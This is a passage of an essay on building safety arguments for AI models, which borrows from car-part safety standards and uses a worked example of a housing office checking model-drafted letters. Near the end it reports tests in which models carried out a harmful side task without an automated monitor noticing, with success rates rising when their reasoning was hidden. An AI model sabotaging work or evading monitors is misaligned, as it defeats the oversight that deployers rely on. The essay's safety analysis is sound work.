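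No single safeguard is likely to be enough. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 as a programming agent on 61 cyber requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, so a safety argument couldn't rest on its refusals alone. The test left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so it didn't measure how many forbidden requests would succeed there. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, and that nobody can say whether a much higher rate is acceptable without knowing the context of use.

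Filters also help little when the request looks innocent, as with the phishing email. AI Snake Oil suggests that developers review whole accounts after an attack. An analyst can compare hundreds of requests from one customer with the attack, and so has far more evidence than a filter that checks one message. The developer can do this only if it or another company hosts the model and keeps records, and the attack may have succeeded by the time of the review.

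Safeguards against misuse don't prevent ordinary mistakes. A filter that blocks every question about weapons will still let through a letter with the wrong appointment date. The developer needs a separate argument that the model is safe for writing such letters, and the deployer has most of the facts needed to make it.

### Sharing the argument with deployers

Suppliers of car parts have a similar problem. A company that makes electric motors may want to sell the same motor to several carmakers, some of which haven't designed their cars yet. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, lets the company develop the motor as a "safety element out of context". The company makes assumptions about the kind of car the motor will go into and shows that the motor is safe enough for that kind of car. Each carmaker then checks whether its car fits those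 assumptions.

The table applies the procedure to a motor and to version 2.1. The limits and assumptions are invented.

| Step | Electric motor | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assume a setting | One motor drives the rear axle, and the car's controller can cut its power. | The deployer supplies the records. Someone who knows them checks each draft. |
| 2. Set safety requirements for that setting | After a fault, the motor must stop driving the wheels within a tenth of a second. | No more than 5% of drafts may contain a wrong date or sum. |
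| 3. Build and test | The supplier triggers faults and times the motor. | The developer finds errors in 30 of 1,000 drafts. |
| 4. Hand over the assumptions | The safety manual specifies the axle and the controller. | The model card specifies the records, the check, English and a length of up to 300 words. |
| 5. Compare them with the real setting | The carmaker checks its design against the manual. | The housing office samples its logs to see whether officers check the drafts. |
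| 6. Deal with any mismatch | The carmaker shows that the difference is harmless, changes the car or asks for a different motor. | The office shows that the difference is harmless, changes its procedure or asks for a better model. |

The housing office can now finish the developer's argument by showing that fewer than 20 faulty letters a month reach tenants. Its sample of 50 letters was too small to show this. Suppose it samples 300 letters and finds that officers checked every one. At most about 1% of letters then go out unchecked, or 60 a month. At the developer's error rate of 3%, about 1.8 of those would be faulty. If officers miss one in ten of the errors in the other 5,940 letters, another 17.8 faulty letters would reach tenants. The total is 19.6, just under the limit of 20.

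Neither organisation could have reached that figure alone. The office didn't have to repeat the developer's 1,000 tests, nor did the developer have to inspect the office's logs. The neighbouring city, which sends every draft automatically, would see at step 5 that it doesn't meet the developer's assumption about checking. It would have to either add a check before sending or stop citing the developer's argument.

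For the handover to work, the developer has to describe faults in a form that deployers can use. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting a method from the chemical industry, in which engineers consider each flow through a plant and ask what would happen if it stopped, started at the wrong time, became too large or carried the wrong substance. They present this as a direction for research, but a simple version for letters could cover drafts that omit one of the tenant's questions, promise a repair that nobody has booked, or use another tenant's record. If the developer published an error rate for each fault, the office would know which ones its officers should look for first.

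The comparison with car parts has limits, most obviously because a general-purpose model can be used in many more settings. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor that a carmaker could install in four different arrangements, such as one motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel. With a motor at each wheel, a fault in one could pull the car to one side. One of them advised on this example, and they found it harder to analyse all the possible arrangements than an actual design. If four arrangements are difficult to analyse, the 8,000 combinations of task, user, setting and access counted earlier are far beyond any developer. A developer would have to make assumptions about a few dozen classes of use and offer no safety argument for the rest.

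A motor also receives a narrow range of commands, whereas people can ask a language model for anything. The office might confirm all of the developer's assumptions in March, and in April an officer might ask the tool whether a tenant qualifies for a lower rent, which those assumptions don't cover. Deployers therefore have to repeat the comparison or restrict what the tool accepts. They are also much more likely to train a model further than a carmaker is to rebuild a motor, and the developer's test results may no longer apply after that training.

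Carmakers employ safety engineers and regulators can order recalls, but a housing charity may have no staff who can check the developer's assumptions and no one requiring it to. A public chat app has no separate deployer, so the developer has to check its own assumptions. Criminals who get access to a model will ignore the developer's assumptions about responsible use. Sharing the safety argument with deployers can work when they are honest and skilled enough, but the developer still needs an inability or control argument for weapons and other severe misuse.

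Even careful deployers can miss a fault that they all share. When several components fail in the same way at the same time, safety engineers call it a common mode failure. Suppose the housing office replaces its officers with a second copy of version 2.1 that checks the first copy's drafts. If both copies misread records in the same way, the checker might miss 80% of the errors instead of the officers' 10%, and the number of faulty letters would rise from 18 a month to 144. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models may share limitations if they learned from the same data. The developer should therefore state that its argument assumes a human check, which another copy of the model cannot replace.

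### What current risk reports assume about use

Clymer and colleagues include a step in which developers justify their assumptions about deployment, such as the assumption that companies with permission to train a model further will follow the terms of service. A developer could support this assumption by showing how it vets those companies, what it monitors and how often it finds violations. Citing the terms isn't enough, because they don't show whether companies follow them.

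Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section of about three pages called "Key assumptions" in its assessment of the risk that people lose control of the model. The chapters on biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation have threat models but no section with that title. The argument about misuse needs assumptions too. Google tested its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and those tests are relevant only if users can't get around the safeguards. Google also gives vetted defenders access without the usual guardrails, so it has to assume that its vetting keeps attackers out and that defenders protect their accounts, because someone who stole a defender's password would not face the safeguards Google tested.

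Anthropic's published summary of Sonnet 5.5 describes what the model is good at, but the summary's safety conclusions don't appear to depend on that description. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies on filters, which work only if requests pass through them and nobody steals the weights. For more advanced weapons, it relies mostly on comparisons with other models. Setting aside intended uses is sensible for weapons, because attackers don't restrict themselves to those uses. But it also means that a housing office can't take Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk as evidence that Sonnet writes accurate letters.

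Use matters more to Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low in its August 2026 Risk Report, after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain. It has also tested whether models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor detecting it. When the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. When the reasoning was hidden, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 49%.

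The reassuring results for Sonnet and Haiku therefore depend on the assumption that a monitor is reading the reasoning. A company that lets an agent work overnight on its payroll system needs to know whether anyone has set one up there. A model card could state this assumption by listing unattended work as an intended use only when a monitor reads the model's reasoning. A deployer could check that condition, unlike a general statement that alignment risk is low.

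Risk reports may also define their scope more by the model than by its use. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued mainly from evidence about Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which the report would also cover later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions. Anthropic left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release so that the analysis would apply more easily to later models. Reusing a report in this way saves work when a new model is nearly the same as an old one. But evidence from after release is the most likely to show that people have started giving a model more access or less supervision. If customers who used to ask for advice on code now let the model change it without review, the risk profile may have changed even though the capabilities have not.

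Some of this information is already covered by the EU's Code of Practice. Providers that follow the Code send regulators a report on their most capable models, describing how people have used each model and how the provider expects it to be used, including in building or overseeing other models. An answer such as "writing, coding and research" would reveal very little, but the Code also calls for the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A useful answer might be, "Our assessment no longer holds if customers let the model change live software without a monitor that reads its reasoning." The provider would then know what to look for after release, and customers could check their own records to see whether they had used the model this way.
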